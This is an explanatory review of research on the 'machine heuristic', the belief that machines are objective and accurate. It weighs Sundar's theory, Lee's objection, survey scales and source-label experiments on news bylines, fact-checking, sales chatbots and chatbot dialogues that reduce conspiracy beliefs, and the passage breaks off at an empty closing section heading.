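# The machine heuristic: the assumption that machines are objective and accurate

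## The theory: how a machine cue is supposed to produce trust

The machine heuristic is a rule of thumb that people apply without checking the case at hand: machines are more objective, accurate or secure than people. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies media effects at Pennsylvania State University, named it in 2008 to explain why readers sometimes think better of information when they believe a machine supplied it. Researchers now use it widely to explain how people respond to chatbots and other AI systems. The idea combines three claims that need separate evidence: that people hold the belief, that a machine cue triggers it, and that it leads them into error.

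Suppose a news site shows the same story to two large groups of readers, labelled as chosen by an editor for one group and by a computer for the other. If nothing else differs and the second group rates the story as fairer, the label must account for the difference. A source label like this is a statement, true or false, that a message or decision comes from a machine or a person. It is one kind of cue. A cue is anything on an interface that can trigger a heuristic, a general rule of judgement already in a person's memory, such as "experts can be trusted", that saves the effort of examining the particular message.

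### From a feature of the medium to a judgement of credibility

People have traditionally judged information by its source, but Sundar (2008), writing about young people and the web in *The MAIN Model*, noted that the source is often hard to identify online. A friend might email something from a newsgroup, where a stranger had posted it from a newspaper's site, which had taken it from a wire service. Few readers will assess every link in such a chain, and there is too much material to assess anyway. Sundar argued that they instead rely on cues, many of which come from the technology rather than the content.

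MAIN stands for four features of digital media. Modality is the form of the content (text, sound, video). Agency concerns who or what the reader takes the source to be. Interactivity is what the user can do to the system and how it responds, and navigability is how the user moves around in it. Sundar calls these features affordances, meaning actions that a person perceives a medium to allow. For example, most people see a mouse as something to point and click with, but Sundar imagines a pianist who takes it for a foot pedal.

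The model is a chain from one of these features to a judgement. Sundar illustrates it with an online shop. The feature is interactivity, and the cue is an invitation to chat live with a customer-service agent. The invitation triggers a rule about service. The shopper infers that a shop with good service also supplies good information, and so finds the site credible. In the news story, the feature is agency, the cue is the line naming the computer, and the rule is the machine heuristic. The reader infers that the story is objective, and therefore credible, without having to examine it.

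The machine heuristic is one of nearly thirty rules in the chapter, and Sundar calls the list incomplete. A single feature can also carry conflicting cues. A long menu suggests that a site holds plenty of information, but also that any particular piece will be hard to find. Flashy new media formats may impress one user and make another suspect a gimmick. The model is therefore better at explaining a result afterward than at predicting it, because it does not specify in advance which rule will prevail.

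According to Sundar, a rule can operate only under three conditions, which he takes from the psychologists Serena Chen and Shelly Chaiken. His example is a web page about safe sex that carries an endorsement from the American Medical Association.

- The cue must be available: the reader has the association's name in mind when deciding whether to believe the page.
- The rule must be accessible, meaning that "experts can be trusted" comes readily to mind. Rules that a person uses often come more readily.
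- The rule must be applicable. Expertise matters to the accuracy of medical information, so here it is.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. One reader may overlook the machine label. Another may notice it but have no particular faith in computers. A third may have that faith but not apply it, because a belief that computers are objective has little bearing on whether a letter of condolence is kind. When a label makes no difference to people's ratings, researchers cannot tell from the ratings alone which condition failed.

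### The experiment behind the idea

Sundar's evidence for the machine heuristic came from an experiment that predated the term. In *Conceptualizing sources in online news*, Sundar and Nass (2001) had 48 people read the same six news stories through an online service. The researchers told one group that news editors had selected the stories, another that their computer terminal had, and a third that other users of the service had. The fourth group believed they had selected the stories themselves. According to *Are Online News Editors Devalued Despots?*, a summary on Georgetown University's Gnovis Blog, these participants picked from a list of headlines that all led to the same article. After each story, participants filled out a paper questionnaire about it.

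The supposed source of the stories changed their ratings significantly. Participants rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought editors had, and the machine heuristic rests on this result. But ratings were highest when the supposed source was other users, whom Sundar calls the "psychological favorite". Participants liked the stories more and thought them better when other users had supposedly chosen them than when editors or the participants themselves had. According to the Gnovis Blog, participants who had supposedly chosen the stories themselves gave ratings much like those of participants who thought editors had chosen them.

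The theory requires that people can treat a machine itself, such as a terminal that chooses news, as a source, rather than thinking of the people who programmed it. Sundar and Nass tested this in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* by giving everyone an identical session with a computer, but telling some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently. A second study replaced the programmer with a hypothetical networker and again found differences. People therefore do seem able to treat the machine as a source, but the studies don't show what they believe about it.

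The belief that machines are objective entered the theory only with Sundar's 2008 chapter. He wrote that the computer's advantage over editors was "probably because of the operation of the machine heuristic", the rule that if a machine chose the story, the choice must be objective and free of ideological bias. An interface that looks like a machine may therefore lead people to credit it with "randomness, objectivity, and other mechanical characteristics". Later work added accuracy and security, which are part of the current definition.

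The 2001 experiment is better described as the origin of the machine heuristic hypothesis than as a test of it. It had about twelve people per group, if the groups were equal, and it measured what participants thought of the stories, not whether they believed machines to be unbiased. Other explanations fit the difference between the computer and editor results about as well. Participants may have had a low opinion of editors, or they may have found the idea of a computer that picks the news new and clever. (The MAIN model has a separate heuristic for novelty.) Objectivity also doesn't easily explain why stories chosen by other users did well, since people don't generally expect a crowd of readers to be free of opinions. Sundar explains that result by the bandwagon heuristic, the rule that if others think a story is good, I should too. That may well be correct, but the experiment didn't measure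 whether participants used either heuristic.

Sundar suggested that researchers could test for a heuristic by asking people about it, since it is a rule they carry in their heads. He conceded that rules which operate automatically may be harder to draw out. Later researchers took up the suggestion, including in a 2019 experiment on giving out credit card details.

### When the machine looks human

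If a machine-like appearance triggers the machine heuristic, a human-like one should weaken it, as Sundar says. People are expected to see an interface as less objective if it has a face, a voice or a personality.

People may also start to apply a rival rule based on social presence, the sense of communicating with a social being rather than an object. According to Sundar, social presence can "toggle" with the machine heuristic, and the content determines which adds more to credibility. The machine heuristic should help more with selecting news, where people want impartiality, and social presence should help more with emotional matters. His example is Ramona, an early online chatbot with a human persona. People trusted it and disclosed personal information to it even though they had little or no experience with it.

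On this account, the same design decision can raise or lower trust. A bank that gives its fraud-detection system a friendly name and a cartoon face might lose some of the trust people place in machines, while the same face on a system that comforts the bereaved might help. This prediction is reasonable and testable. But Sundar also reports, from earlier research, that people sense a social presence in computers with no human features, and even show loyalty to a particular machine. A plain grey terminal might therefore trigger either the machine heuristic or the social presence heuristic. Human-like cues make the social presence heuristic more likely, but the chapter gives no general account of what makes the machine heuristic more likely.

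### Trust from cues and trust from use

People can also draw on their own experience with a machine, not just its label. Someone who has used a navigation app for five years has watched it succeed and fail many times. Sundar (2020), in *Rise of Machine Agency*, accounts for this in a framework called HAII-TIME, which applies his broader Theory of Interactive Media Effects (TIME) to human-AI interaction (HAII). The framework separates the symbolic effects of a technology's features, which come from what the features suggest, from their enabling effects, which come from what the features let people do.

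Penn State's *Using cues and actions to help people get along with artificial intelligence* reports Sundar's explanation of the two routes. The cue route depends on "superficial indicators of how the AI looks or what it apparently does". The machine heuristic belongs to this route, and Sundar had widened it by this time. He said that identifying a chatbot as a machine leads people to apply all their stereotypes about machines, including coldness and rigidity as well as accuracy and precision. In this version, a machine label can lower trust as easily as raise it.

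The action route depends on working with the system. Sundar describes this as collaboration and notes that it has drawbacks, since a smart speaker that keeps asking questions defeats the purpose of having one. People who have had bad recommendations from an algorithm, or have fallen for a deepfake, may also come to distrust AI in general. Sundar calls this algorithm aversion, a term researchers also use more narrowly for giving an algorithm less weight than a person.

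An experiment that changes only a label tests only the cue route. Yet one of Sundar's own examples of excessive trust is a pilot who relies so completely on the autopilot that a malfunction catches him off guard. His trust is hard to attribute to a cue, because he has presumably seen the autopilot work on many flights. He may trust it too much, but he has grounds for trust that a reader looking at an unfamiliar label does not.

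### Lee's objection

Eun-Ju Lee, a communication researcher at Seoul National University, thinks the machine heuristic conflicts with an older idea in the same field, that computers are social actors. According to this idea, people unthinkingly treat computers as they treat other people. Clifford Nass, Sundar's co-author in 2001 and Lee's doctoral supervisor, developed it in the 1990s. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) gives the usual summary of the findings, that users are polite to computers, return their favours and judge their personalities while knowing they are dealing with machines.

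Lee published her argument in 2024 and restated it in an interview that Lin and Chang (2025) published as *Minding the source*. She points out that researchers use the machine heuristic to explain why people respond differently to machines and humans. The older thesis holds that people respond to both in much the same way because of mindlessness, meaning that they don't think about what they are dealing with. But heuristics influence people most when they put little effort into thinking. A machine heuristic should therefore widen the gap between responses to machines and humans when people are being mindless, which is when the older thesis predicts no gap.

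Her solution is to make the machine heuristic conditional. People apply it only when they are mindful of the source, which happens when something fails to match their expectations. Customers might chat with an automated assistant as they would with any clerk, until it gives an answer no clerk would give. Then they think about what is answering them, and their beliefs about machines begin to affect their judgement.

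Lee's argument weakens Sundar's theory less than it first appears to, because it depends on heuristics belonging mainly to effortless thought. Sundar had written in 2008 that using a heuristic "does not automatically mean heuristic processing", since people can also apply one on purpose, as a step in careful reasoning. In his medical example, a reader notes that experts are recommending safe-sex practices and works out that casual sex must be fairly common. Similarly, a reader could notice that an algorithm had picked a story, reason that algorithms don't belong to a political party, and trust the selection more. This reader would be using the machine heuristic while being mindful of the source, which the MAIN model does not rule out.

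Sundar adds, however, that people are more often unaware that they are using a heuristic, and Lee's objection stands in those cases. His "toggle" between the machine heuristic and social presence names the problem she describes but gives no rule for which of the two will apply. Lee offers such a rule, and her model is best read as repairing the theory where it is vaguest.

The repair rests on two assumptions, and the evidence for both is mixed. One is that people treat computers socially because they are not thinking. Kim and Sundar, in *Anthropomorphism of computers*, tested this with a health website, varying its interactivity and whether it had a human-like agent. They found evidence that people treat computers as human mindlessly. Lombard and Xu, however, regard mindlessness and anthropomorphism as two explanations that a single theory should combine. If some people are polite to a chatbot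 deliberately, because they think of it as somewhat like a person, then paying attention to the source will not always make the difference between machine and human more apparent.

The other assumption concerns failed expectations. Lew and Walther (2023) examined whether people judge chatbots by reacting to departures from what they expected of their partner, or by following a learned script for conversation whoever the partner is. The results favoured the script. People found partners who replied quickly and built on what the other person had said the most credible, whether human or chatbot, although they consistently found the chatbots less socially attractive. The study predates Lee's article and did not test her model, so it is only indirect evidence against failed expectations as the trigger. Lee told Lin and Chang that the model still needed empirical testing.

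The two theories differ on whether a plain, unsurprising label is enough to trigger the machine heuristic. For Sundar it is, provided that the reader notices the label, holds the heuristic and finds it relevant. For Lee, something surprising must also prompt the reader to think about the source. One recent result is closer to Sundar's version. *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) found that a human or AI label had no consistent effect on people's evaluations. In a post hoc analysis, the label made a difference only among people who believed strongly in the machine heuristic.

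## Surveys and interviews: who holds the belief and what it contains

The simplest way to find out whether people hold the machine heuristic is to ask them, as Sundar proposed in 2008. Deciding what to ask is harder, because researchers have changed their description of the belief several times since then.

### From objectivity to superior performance

In 2008 the machine heuristic was the rule that a computer chooses news objectively, without ideological bias. By 2019 Sundar was studying personal data, and Penn State described the heuristic as a bias toward seeing machines as "more trustworthy and secure than people". *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) defined it as the rule that machines are more accurate and precise than humans. *Machine heuristic* (Yang and Sundar, 2024) gives the broadest definition so far, an assumption that machines perform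 better than people in general. The older senses remain in use. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (2026) describes a shortcut by which people see a computer's content as more objective and free from human biases, emotions and hidden intentions.

A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. Someone may think a bank's computer is less likely than a clerk to steal a card number, but also think the bank's lending software treats some applicants unfairly. If this person readily types in the card number, that supports the 2019 version of the heuristic but isn't evidence for or against the 2008 version. The definition based on "superior performance" conveniently covers both versions, but it is harder to refute because almost any favourable response to a machine fits it.

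Some evidence suggests that people can hold one part of the belief without the others. *Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022), a study of video recommendations, asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 their agreement with three statements from earlier research on the heuristic: machines are more objective than humans, they make better decisions about ethics, and their decisions don't harm others. The three ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.56. Alpha normally runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when people's answers to a set of items are more strongly correlated. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. For three items, 0.56 implies an average correlation of only about 0.3 between pairs, so people who thought machines were objective were only somewhat more likely to think them ethical or harmless. The study nevertheless treated the three statements as one measure, called "trust in machine".

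### Yang and Sundar's scale

Yang and Sundar set out to replace such improvised measures with a tested one. They ran three surveys, with 1,129 participants in all.

In the first, 270 people answered open-ended questions. Yang and Sundar used these answers and their own analysis of the concept to write a pool of possible questionnaire items. Including participants' answers helps prevent the questionnaire from containing only the researchers' idea of what people believe.

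They then gave the items to 448 people as a closed survey and ran an exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that the same people tend to rate high or low together, without the researcher specifying the groups beforehand. If people who call machines "fast" also tend to call them "productive", the analysis puts the two words in one group, on the assumption that a single underlying opinion produces both answers.

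An exploratory analysis will find some grouping in almost any data, and that grouping may be an accident of the sample. Yang and Sundar therefore surveyed another 411 people and ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well the new answers fit a grouping fixed in advance.

The result has seven items that measure how strongly a person holds the heuristic, and six sets of descriptive labels for machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. At least two of these, "rigid" and "superfluous", are unflattering and may seem odd in a belief that machines are superior, although rigidity could be an advantage where people want the same rule applied to everyone. None of the sets is named after security, which was central to the 2019 definition.

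The seven items reflect the belief as a whole, so a person who holds it strongly should agree with all of them. The labels are what Yang and Sundar call "formative indicators", meaning that together they make up the belief. They need not go together, so the scale allows for a person who finds machines efficient but not fair. A researcher who uses only the seven items loses that information.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used only the seven items, adapting them for an experiment in which people discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. One item reads "I trust AI more than humans when discussing my beliefs", and another describes AI as better than people for such discussions. The adapted items had an alpha of 0.97, which for seven items implies an average correlation of about 0.8. Answers this uniform make the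 score reliable, but they also suggest that participants were answering much the same question seven times. The score measures how much a person prefers AI to people for these discussions, but not whether the reason is fairness, expertise or something else.

### Who applies which rule

Some people apply an opposite rule, the negative machine heuristic, that machines cannot make nuanced or subjective judgements. Molina and Sundar studied what kind of person applies each rule to content moderation, the work of finding and removing harmful posts on social media.

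Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence* describes a study in which researchers told 676 people in the United States that they were helping to test a moderation system still in development. Participants read definitions of hate speech and suicidal ideation, then saw one of four posts, which the system had either flagged or not. The researchers told them that an AI, a human or both had made the decision. Participants then answered questions about their trust in other people and in AI, their politics and their experience with technology.

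People who distrusted other people tended to trust the AI's classification more. Sundar attributes this to the belief that machines are "accurate, objective and free from ideological bias", which is the 2008 sense of the heuristic. Power users, who have a lot of experience with information technology, trusted the AI less because they believed that machines miss the nuances of human language. Conservatives were more likely to trust AI moderation, and the researchers suggest that distrust of mainstream media and social media companies may explain this. Fear of AI also helped predict which rule a person would apply.

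Penn State reports the direction of these patterns but no effect sizes, so they are better read as tendencies than as predictions of who will trust a machine. The finding about power users may also be out of date. It comes from before chatbots were widely used, when software handled nuance much worse than it does now, and the power users may have been right about the systems they knew.

The result on distrust is the most interesting of these because the heuristic compares machines with humans. People can rank machines higher because they think well of machines or badly of humans. Someone who believes that every human moderator has an agenda might prefer an AI without having any view about its accuracy. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta, 2025) reports a similar pattern in people's choice of guidance for decisions and calls it "deferred trust", though the sample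 was homogeneous and the scenarios were static. If this reading is right, measures of faith in machines partly capture distrust of humans.

A person could consistently believe both the positive and negative rules, so despite their names they are not two ends of one scale. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that users might trust an AI fact-checker because it accurately spots the tell-tale features of fake news, or distrust it because it lacks the subjectivity needed to corroborate evidence. For someone who believes both, which belief matters depends on what they think fact-checking involves.

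### Explanations in people's own words

Open answers sometimes reveal how people reached their views, which agreement with a questionnaire item doesn't. For *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024), Inie showed more than 450 people from over 30 countries eight pairs of fictional AI products, such as a restaurant recommender and an investment adviser. Participants chose which product in each pair they would be more likely to trust and could explain why. Inie analysed almost 3,000 of these explanations.

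A participant from South Africa expected one product to be more accurate because "it will feed off data that I give it". This is a reason, good or bad, based on how a particular system works, whereas the machine heuristic is a rule that people apply without looking at the case. On a questionnaire, the answer would still look like the heuristic. Inie sorted the explanations into four lines of reasoning, and the name of one, "Human favoritism", suggests the opposite of the heuristic. But participants were choosing between two machines, so the survey doesn't show how many would rank a machine above a person.

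Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, examined the heuristic more directly by watching people use a real system and then interviewing them. Between June and August 2023, they studied 30 adults aged 18 to 39 in one country. Twenty were undergraduates, half of them in computer or data science, and ten had no education beyond high school. Each participant used Google and Bing-Chat, Microsoft's chatbot (now Copilot), which wrote answers to questions and cited web pages as sources.

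All participants first researched the same scenario, in which a friend who is short of money wants to buy an expensive juice-based detox kit. They had to find out whether the kit was safe and would do any good. Half started with Bing-Chat and half with Google. They then chose a second topic from a list of ten, which included Ritalin for children and radiation from wireless routers, and used the two tools in the opposite order. The researchers observed the searches and then interviewed each participant for about an hour.

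A dozen participants showed the machine heuristic with Bing-Chat, and none did with Google. One of them, an unemployed young man, said, "This technology knows everything. What do I know compared to it?" Another participant said opening the chatbot's sources "never occurred to me."

Dabran-Zivan and colleagues attribute the difference to the interface. Google gives people a list, so they have to choose a page and think about who wrote it. Bing-Chat gave them a finished answer first and its sources afterwards, which made the chatbot look like the single authority. The same 16 people showed confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes, with both tools, so that bias seems to come from the person. The machine heuristic appeared with only one of the tools, which gives the interface explanation some support. Still, 18 of the 30 people used the same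 chatbot without showing the heuristic, so the interface can't be the whole explanation.

The contrast with Google is also less clear than the count suggests. A machine ranks Google's results, and Sundar proposed the heuristic for exactly this case, in which a machine selects what people read. Participants trusted Google to put good sources near the top, but the researchers did not classify this as the machine heuristic, noting that people still scrolled down and decided for themselves what to open. If the researchers had counted trust in the ranking, the heuristic might have appeared with both tools.

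The dozen participants who relied on the heuristic seem to have used it alongside other ways of judging an answer, since all 30 participants used at least some critical strategies. With Bing-Chat, 27 compared the answers with what they already knew or considered whether the answers were plausible, and half clicked on the sources to check whether the chatbot had summarised them correctly.

Dabran-Zivan and colleagues don't claim that two in five people in the wider population would respond this way. Their sample was small, and most participants had little experience of generative AI, so some of their behavior may have come from trying out an unfamiliar tool. The evidence for the heuristic also comes from interviews held after the task. "I trusted it because it knows everything" may describe a person's thinking during a search, or it may be an explanation they came up with when a researcher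 asked.

### Separating the belief from trust

Researchers usually measure the heuristic to explain trust, which only works if the two are different things. Yet Ballot and colleagues used an item that begins "I trust AI more than humans". *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* uses a standard scale for people's general willingness to trust machines, with the item "My tendency to trust machines is high". Anyone who agrees with one item will probably agree with the other, because they express nearly the same opinion. If a study using such items finds that people who hold the heuristic trust AI more, part of that correlation comes from the similarity of the questions. Items about objectivity or accuracy are safer, since a person can think a machine is objective and still not trust it.

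Measuring an outcome other than trust also helps. Ballot and colleagues measured how far each participant's confidence in the conspiracy theory fell. Among those who knew they were talking to an AI, scores on the seven items correlated at 0.33 with this drop and at 0.51 with how neutral they thought the AI was. Overlapping wording can't easily explain the 0.33 correlation. But participants answered the items after the conversation, and as the researchers acknowledge, those who disliked the AI's arguments may have rated it lower as a result. Asking about the heuristic some days beforehand would remove that possibility.

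A different difficulty appears in the experiment by Jung and colleagues, who showed 233 people a tweet from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Across the whole sample, people who endorsed the heuristic more strongly rated the source as more credible, more objective and less biased. A belief about machines should not improve anyone's opinion of a human journalist, so some of the association may reflect a general tendency to trust sources or to agree with questionnaire statements.

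Surveys and interviews can show that some people believe machines are objective and accurate, and that the strength of this belief varies. In Sundar's terms, they measure how accessible the heuristic is. Even with a perfect scale, they can't show whether a machine cue triggers the belief, because asking whether machines are more objective than people makes respondents think about machines, and a label at the top of an article may not.

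## Experiments that change only the source label

Comparing average ratings under different source labels is not enough to show whether a machine label triggers the machine heuristic. The label might change ratings for unrelated reasons, raising them because it seems novel or lowering them because people resent dealing with a robot. Researchers therefore also measure how strongly each person holds the heuristic and check whether the label affects ratings more among those who hold it strongly.

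### What a triggered belief should look like

Suppose people rate a news story from 1 to 7, and half of them believe that machines are more objective than humans. These invented averages show two possible results.

| Explanation | Readers | Human label | Machine label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label triggers the belief | Believers | 4 | 5 |
| The label triggers the belief | Non-believers | 4 | 4 |
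| The belief is only a general attitude | Believers | 5 | 5 |
| The belief is only a general attitude | Non-believers | 4 | 4 |

If the machine label triggers the belief, it raises believers' ratings by one point and leaves non-believers' ratings unchanged. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the label's effect depends on the belief. If the belief is only a general attitude, believers give higher ratings whatever the label. In both cases, believers would rate machine-labelled stories one point higher than non-believers would, so a study that used only those stories couldn't show which explanation is right.

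The test also reveals effects that an average would hide. If the non-believers held the negative machine heuristic and gave the machine a 3, their one-point drop would cancel the believers' one-point gain, and the label would seem to have no effect. Even a clear interaction leaves some doubt about whether the belief causes the response, because researchers can randomly assign labels but not beliefs. For instance, believers may also have more experience with automated services, and that could be the real reason they respond to the label.

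### Booking a flight and answering a sales call

Sundar and Jinyoung Kim found the interaction that the theory predicts in *Machine heuristic* (2019), their experiment on credit card details. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, they recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants used a chat agent, either human or machine, to find and buy a plane ticket. The agent gave them the flight information and asked for a credit card number. Participants then reported whether they intended to provide it and rated five statements about interacting with machines.

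Participants were more willing to give the number to the machine than to the human. Those who held the heuristic strongly were more willing than the others to give it to the machine, but not to the human. This matches the first pattern in the table. A general tendency to trust or to agree with questionnaire statements would not easily explain the result, because it should have raised willingness under both labels.

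However, the experiment measured stated intentions, and people often don't act on what they say about their privacy. A participant in a simulated booking also risks little by saying yes. The questions may overlap too, since agreeing that machines are safer with personal data is close to agreeing to give them a card number.

Xueming Luo and colleagues measured actual purchases in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Each customer received a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers learned before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot, purchase rates were more than 79.7% lower than with undisclosed chatbots.

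Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The low empathy rating fits the negative machine heuristic, but the low knowledge rating is harder to reconcile with Sundar's theory, because the same chatbot sold as well as a proficient worker when customers didn't know it was a chatbot.

The two experiments' results are compatible because a sales call differs from data entry. Passengers entering a card number have already decided to buy. They need the agent to record the number and not misuse it, so a machine's lack of personal motives is an advantage. People who answer a sales call haven't asked for anything. They have to judge whether the offer suits them, and the caller works for the company whether it is a human or a machine. A belief that machines are secure has little bearing on that decision.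 Disclosing that the caller is a machine also gives people an easy excuse to hang up, although Luo and colleagues found that hang-ups alone didn't explain the result.

### Perceived bias in the news

The strongest support for Sundar's original claim, that people see machines as free of ideological bias, comes from experiments on the hostile media phenomenon. This is the tendency of people with strong views to see balanced coverage as slanted against their side. If readers think machines are unbiased, an AI byline should weaken this tendency.

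*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) reports two experiments from September and November 2022, with 408 and 789 Americans. Everyone read the same article on gun regulation, supposedly from USA Today, with three arguments for and three against. The byline named a human journalist, an AI called JAMIE, or both. Compared with the human byline, the AI byline lowered perceived bias by 0.53 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second, or about a third of a standard deviation. The joint byline had no overall effect in either experiment.

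*AI journalists and reduction of perceived hostile media bias* (2022) adds evidence about the mechanism from two experiments, with 235 and 279 US adults, on abortion and COVID-19 vaccine mandates. Naming an AI journalist as the author led people to judge the source more in line with the machine heuristic, and people who judged it that way tended to perceive less bias. The label was randomly assigned, so its effect on judgements of the source can be read as causal, but the link between those judgements and perceived bias is a correlation. People who found the article fair may have thought better of its AI author for that reason.

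In the gun-regulation experiments, the researchers expected the AI byline to work best on people who already liked AI. Instead, in the first experiment it lowered perceived bias by 0.80 points among people with negative attitudes to AI and 0.49 among those with moderate ones, and had no significant effect on those with positive attitudes. The second experiment showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that people who expected little of AI were pleasantly surprised by a competent article. If so, the byline's effect came from surprise and may have had nothing to do with the machine heuristic. But this wasn't quite the interaction test, because the attitude questions asked about AI in general, such as whether it will benefit humankind. A person can fear what AI will do to society and still expect it to write about guns without bias.

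Readers who see a source as less biased don't necessarily trust it more or want to read it. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, people saw AI journalists as less biased than human ones but liked and trusted the humans more. *Can AI-attributed news challenge partisan news selection* describes an experiment in which 2,011 Americans chose among news sources in a simulated crowded media market. They rated AI-attributed news as negatively as news from the opposing political side, both on trustworthiness and on their willingness to read it.

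In *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, Waddell (2025) tested whether a source label changes readers' beliefs and whether those beliefs change their judgement of a story. In July 2023, 820 Americans read a story about the weather or the stock market under the byline "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter" or "Blake Campbell, reporter". Some versions gave only the data, while others added a contentious interpretation, such as that high temperatures were evidence of climate change. Half of the participants also read a notice beforehand identifying the author.

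About 98% of participants who saw the notice could correctly say whether the author was a human or an algorithm, compared with no more than 53% of those who didn't see it. About half of the people who saw only a byline therefore didn't meet the first of Sundar's three conditions, that the reader has the cue in mind. The same may be true of other experiments that found no effect and didn't check for this. The gun-regulation researchers avoided the problem by explaining AI-written news to everyone in advance and then removing the roughly one-fifth of recruits who failed a check on who the author was.

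But drawing people's attention to the label didn't produce evidence for the theory. Waddell asked participants whether a story written by an algorithm "must be objective" and "must be free of bias". The average answer was 2.89 out of 7, so participants tended to disagree. The algorithm byline didn't significantly raise agreement with these statements or lower perceived bias, even when the story was contentious. Its one clear effect was that participants who had read the notice found the story less credible, authentic and trustworthy when it was attributed to an algorithm.

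Later experiments mostly find little or no difference. *Equally Credible?* (Ptaszek and Metzger, 2026) found that participants rated AI and human news articles about equally credible, with a slight preference for humans in social media posts. Their earlier attitudes to AI made no difference. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) reports preliminary results from 997 participants, in which an AI byline at the top didn't affect credibility, but revealing concealed AI use afterwards lowered it. In the sales experiment, by contrast, late disclosure did less harm than early disclosure. This may be because the customers had already heard the offer, whereas readers who learn late may feel deceived.

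Jung and colleagues came closest to repeating Sundar and Kim's test. In their experiment with accurate and inaccurate tweets, believers gave higher ratings in general (the second pattern in the table), and the label also made a difference among strong believers (the first pattern). However, the label difference came from a post hoc analysis, one the researchers chose after seeing the data, and testing enough subgroups will eventually produce a difference by chance. A significant difference in one subgroup and none in another is also weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the subgroups differ. Jung and colleagues themselves emphasise the lack of an overall effect. They use the term "evanishing effect" to mean that people recognise the label but it doesn't systematically change their evaluations.

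### A label can trigger the belief and still lower ratings

Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, compared fact-checking by a human, an AI, and both together in an experiment with 480 people. The AI label evoked a stronger machine heuristic than the human label, as Sundar's theory predicts, but participants thought the AI's fact-checking was of lower quality and had more negative attitudes toward it. Joint fact-checking also evoked a stronger heuristic, but it raised perceived quality.

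One likely reason is that a label can trigger favourable and unfavourable beliefs together. Liao and colleagues measured both in an experiment with 291 US adults. Trust in a fact-checker depended on how strongly the interface triggered the positive and negative machine heuristics. A system that judged claims by weighing evidence was more likely to trigger the negative heuristic than one that looked for features typical of fake news. A human partner might supply the judgement that people think a machine lacks, which would explain why joint fact-checking did better in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

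The heuristic can also raise expectations that the machine then fails to meet. In *Are you aware of what you are watching?*, 89 South Koreans received the same 14 video recommendations, attributed to either an AI or a human editor. Half of the videos were inappropriate, such as instructions for making a gun with a 3D printer. Participants rated the AI recommender higher than the human one (4.18 vs. 3.62 out of 7). But within the AI group, those who trusted machines more were more negative about the recommendations, the reverse of what Sundar and Kim found. The researchers think these participants expected the AI to know their tastes, which it couldn't because the list was fixed. The result is only suggestive, because the sample was small and answers to the trust questions weren't very consistent with one another. Still, it is a reason not to treat every low rating as a sign that the heuristic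 was absent.

### The same argument from a person or an AI

Ballot and colleagues expected an AI label to make people more open to correction. They recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and asked each to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against that theory over three rounds. The researchers told one group they were talking to an AI, and the other they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The model rewrote its replies in a human-like tone for both groups so that the wording wouldn't differ systematically.

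Confidence in the conspiracy theory, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by about 7 points under the AI label and by 5.88 points more than that under the human label. Participants saw the AI as less neutral than the human by about half a standard deviation (d = -0.52), the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts. Within the AI group, however, participants who endorsed the heuristic more strongly tended to see the AI as more neutral and to change their minds more.

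These findings are compatible because the correlations compare people within the AI group, while the label effect compares that group's average with another group's. Some participants may have trusted the AI because it was a machine, while more of them distrusted it for the same reason. But the correlations don't show that the label triggered the belief, because Ballot and colleagues didn't measure the heuristic in the human-label group. Believers might have changed their minds just as much if they had thought they were talking to a person.

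The size of the label effect is also uncertain. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 180 in the human-label group. The excluded people were similar in age, education and initial belief, but those who remained may have been more trusting. If the 87 had changed their minds only as much as people in the AI group did, including them would reduce the average fall in belief under the human label from about 13 points to 11, and the advantage over the AI label from about 6 points to 4. The exclusions could account for some of the effect, but probably not all of it.

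Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, in which GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. The researchers described GPT-4o to participants as either an AI or an "expert". Confidence in the beliefs fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels.

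This comparison was less clear than Ballot's, because "expert" doesn't have to mean a human. When asked afterwards, 45% of the expert group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result held when Boissin and colleagues excluded those who suspected an AI, although comparing people by what they came to believe during an experiment is less reliable than comparing randomly assigned groups. They also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect, meaning the data fit a simpler statistical model that much better. But the simpler model left out the label, the tone of the messages and all their interactions, so the figure overstates the evidence that the label alone had no effect.

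### Why the results differ

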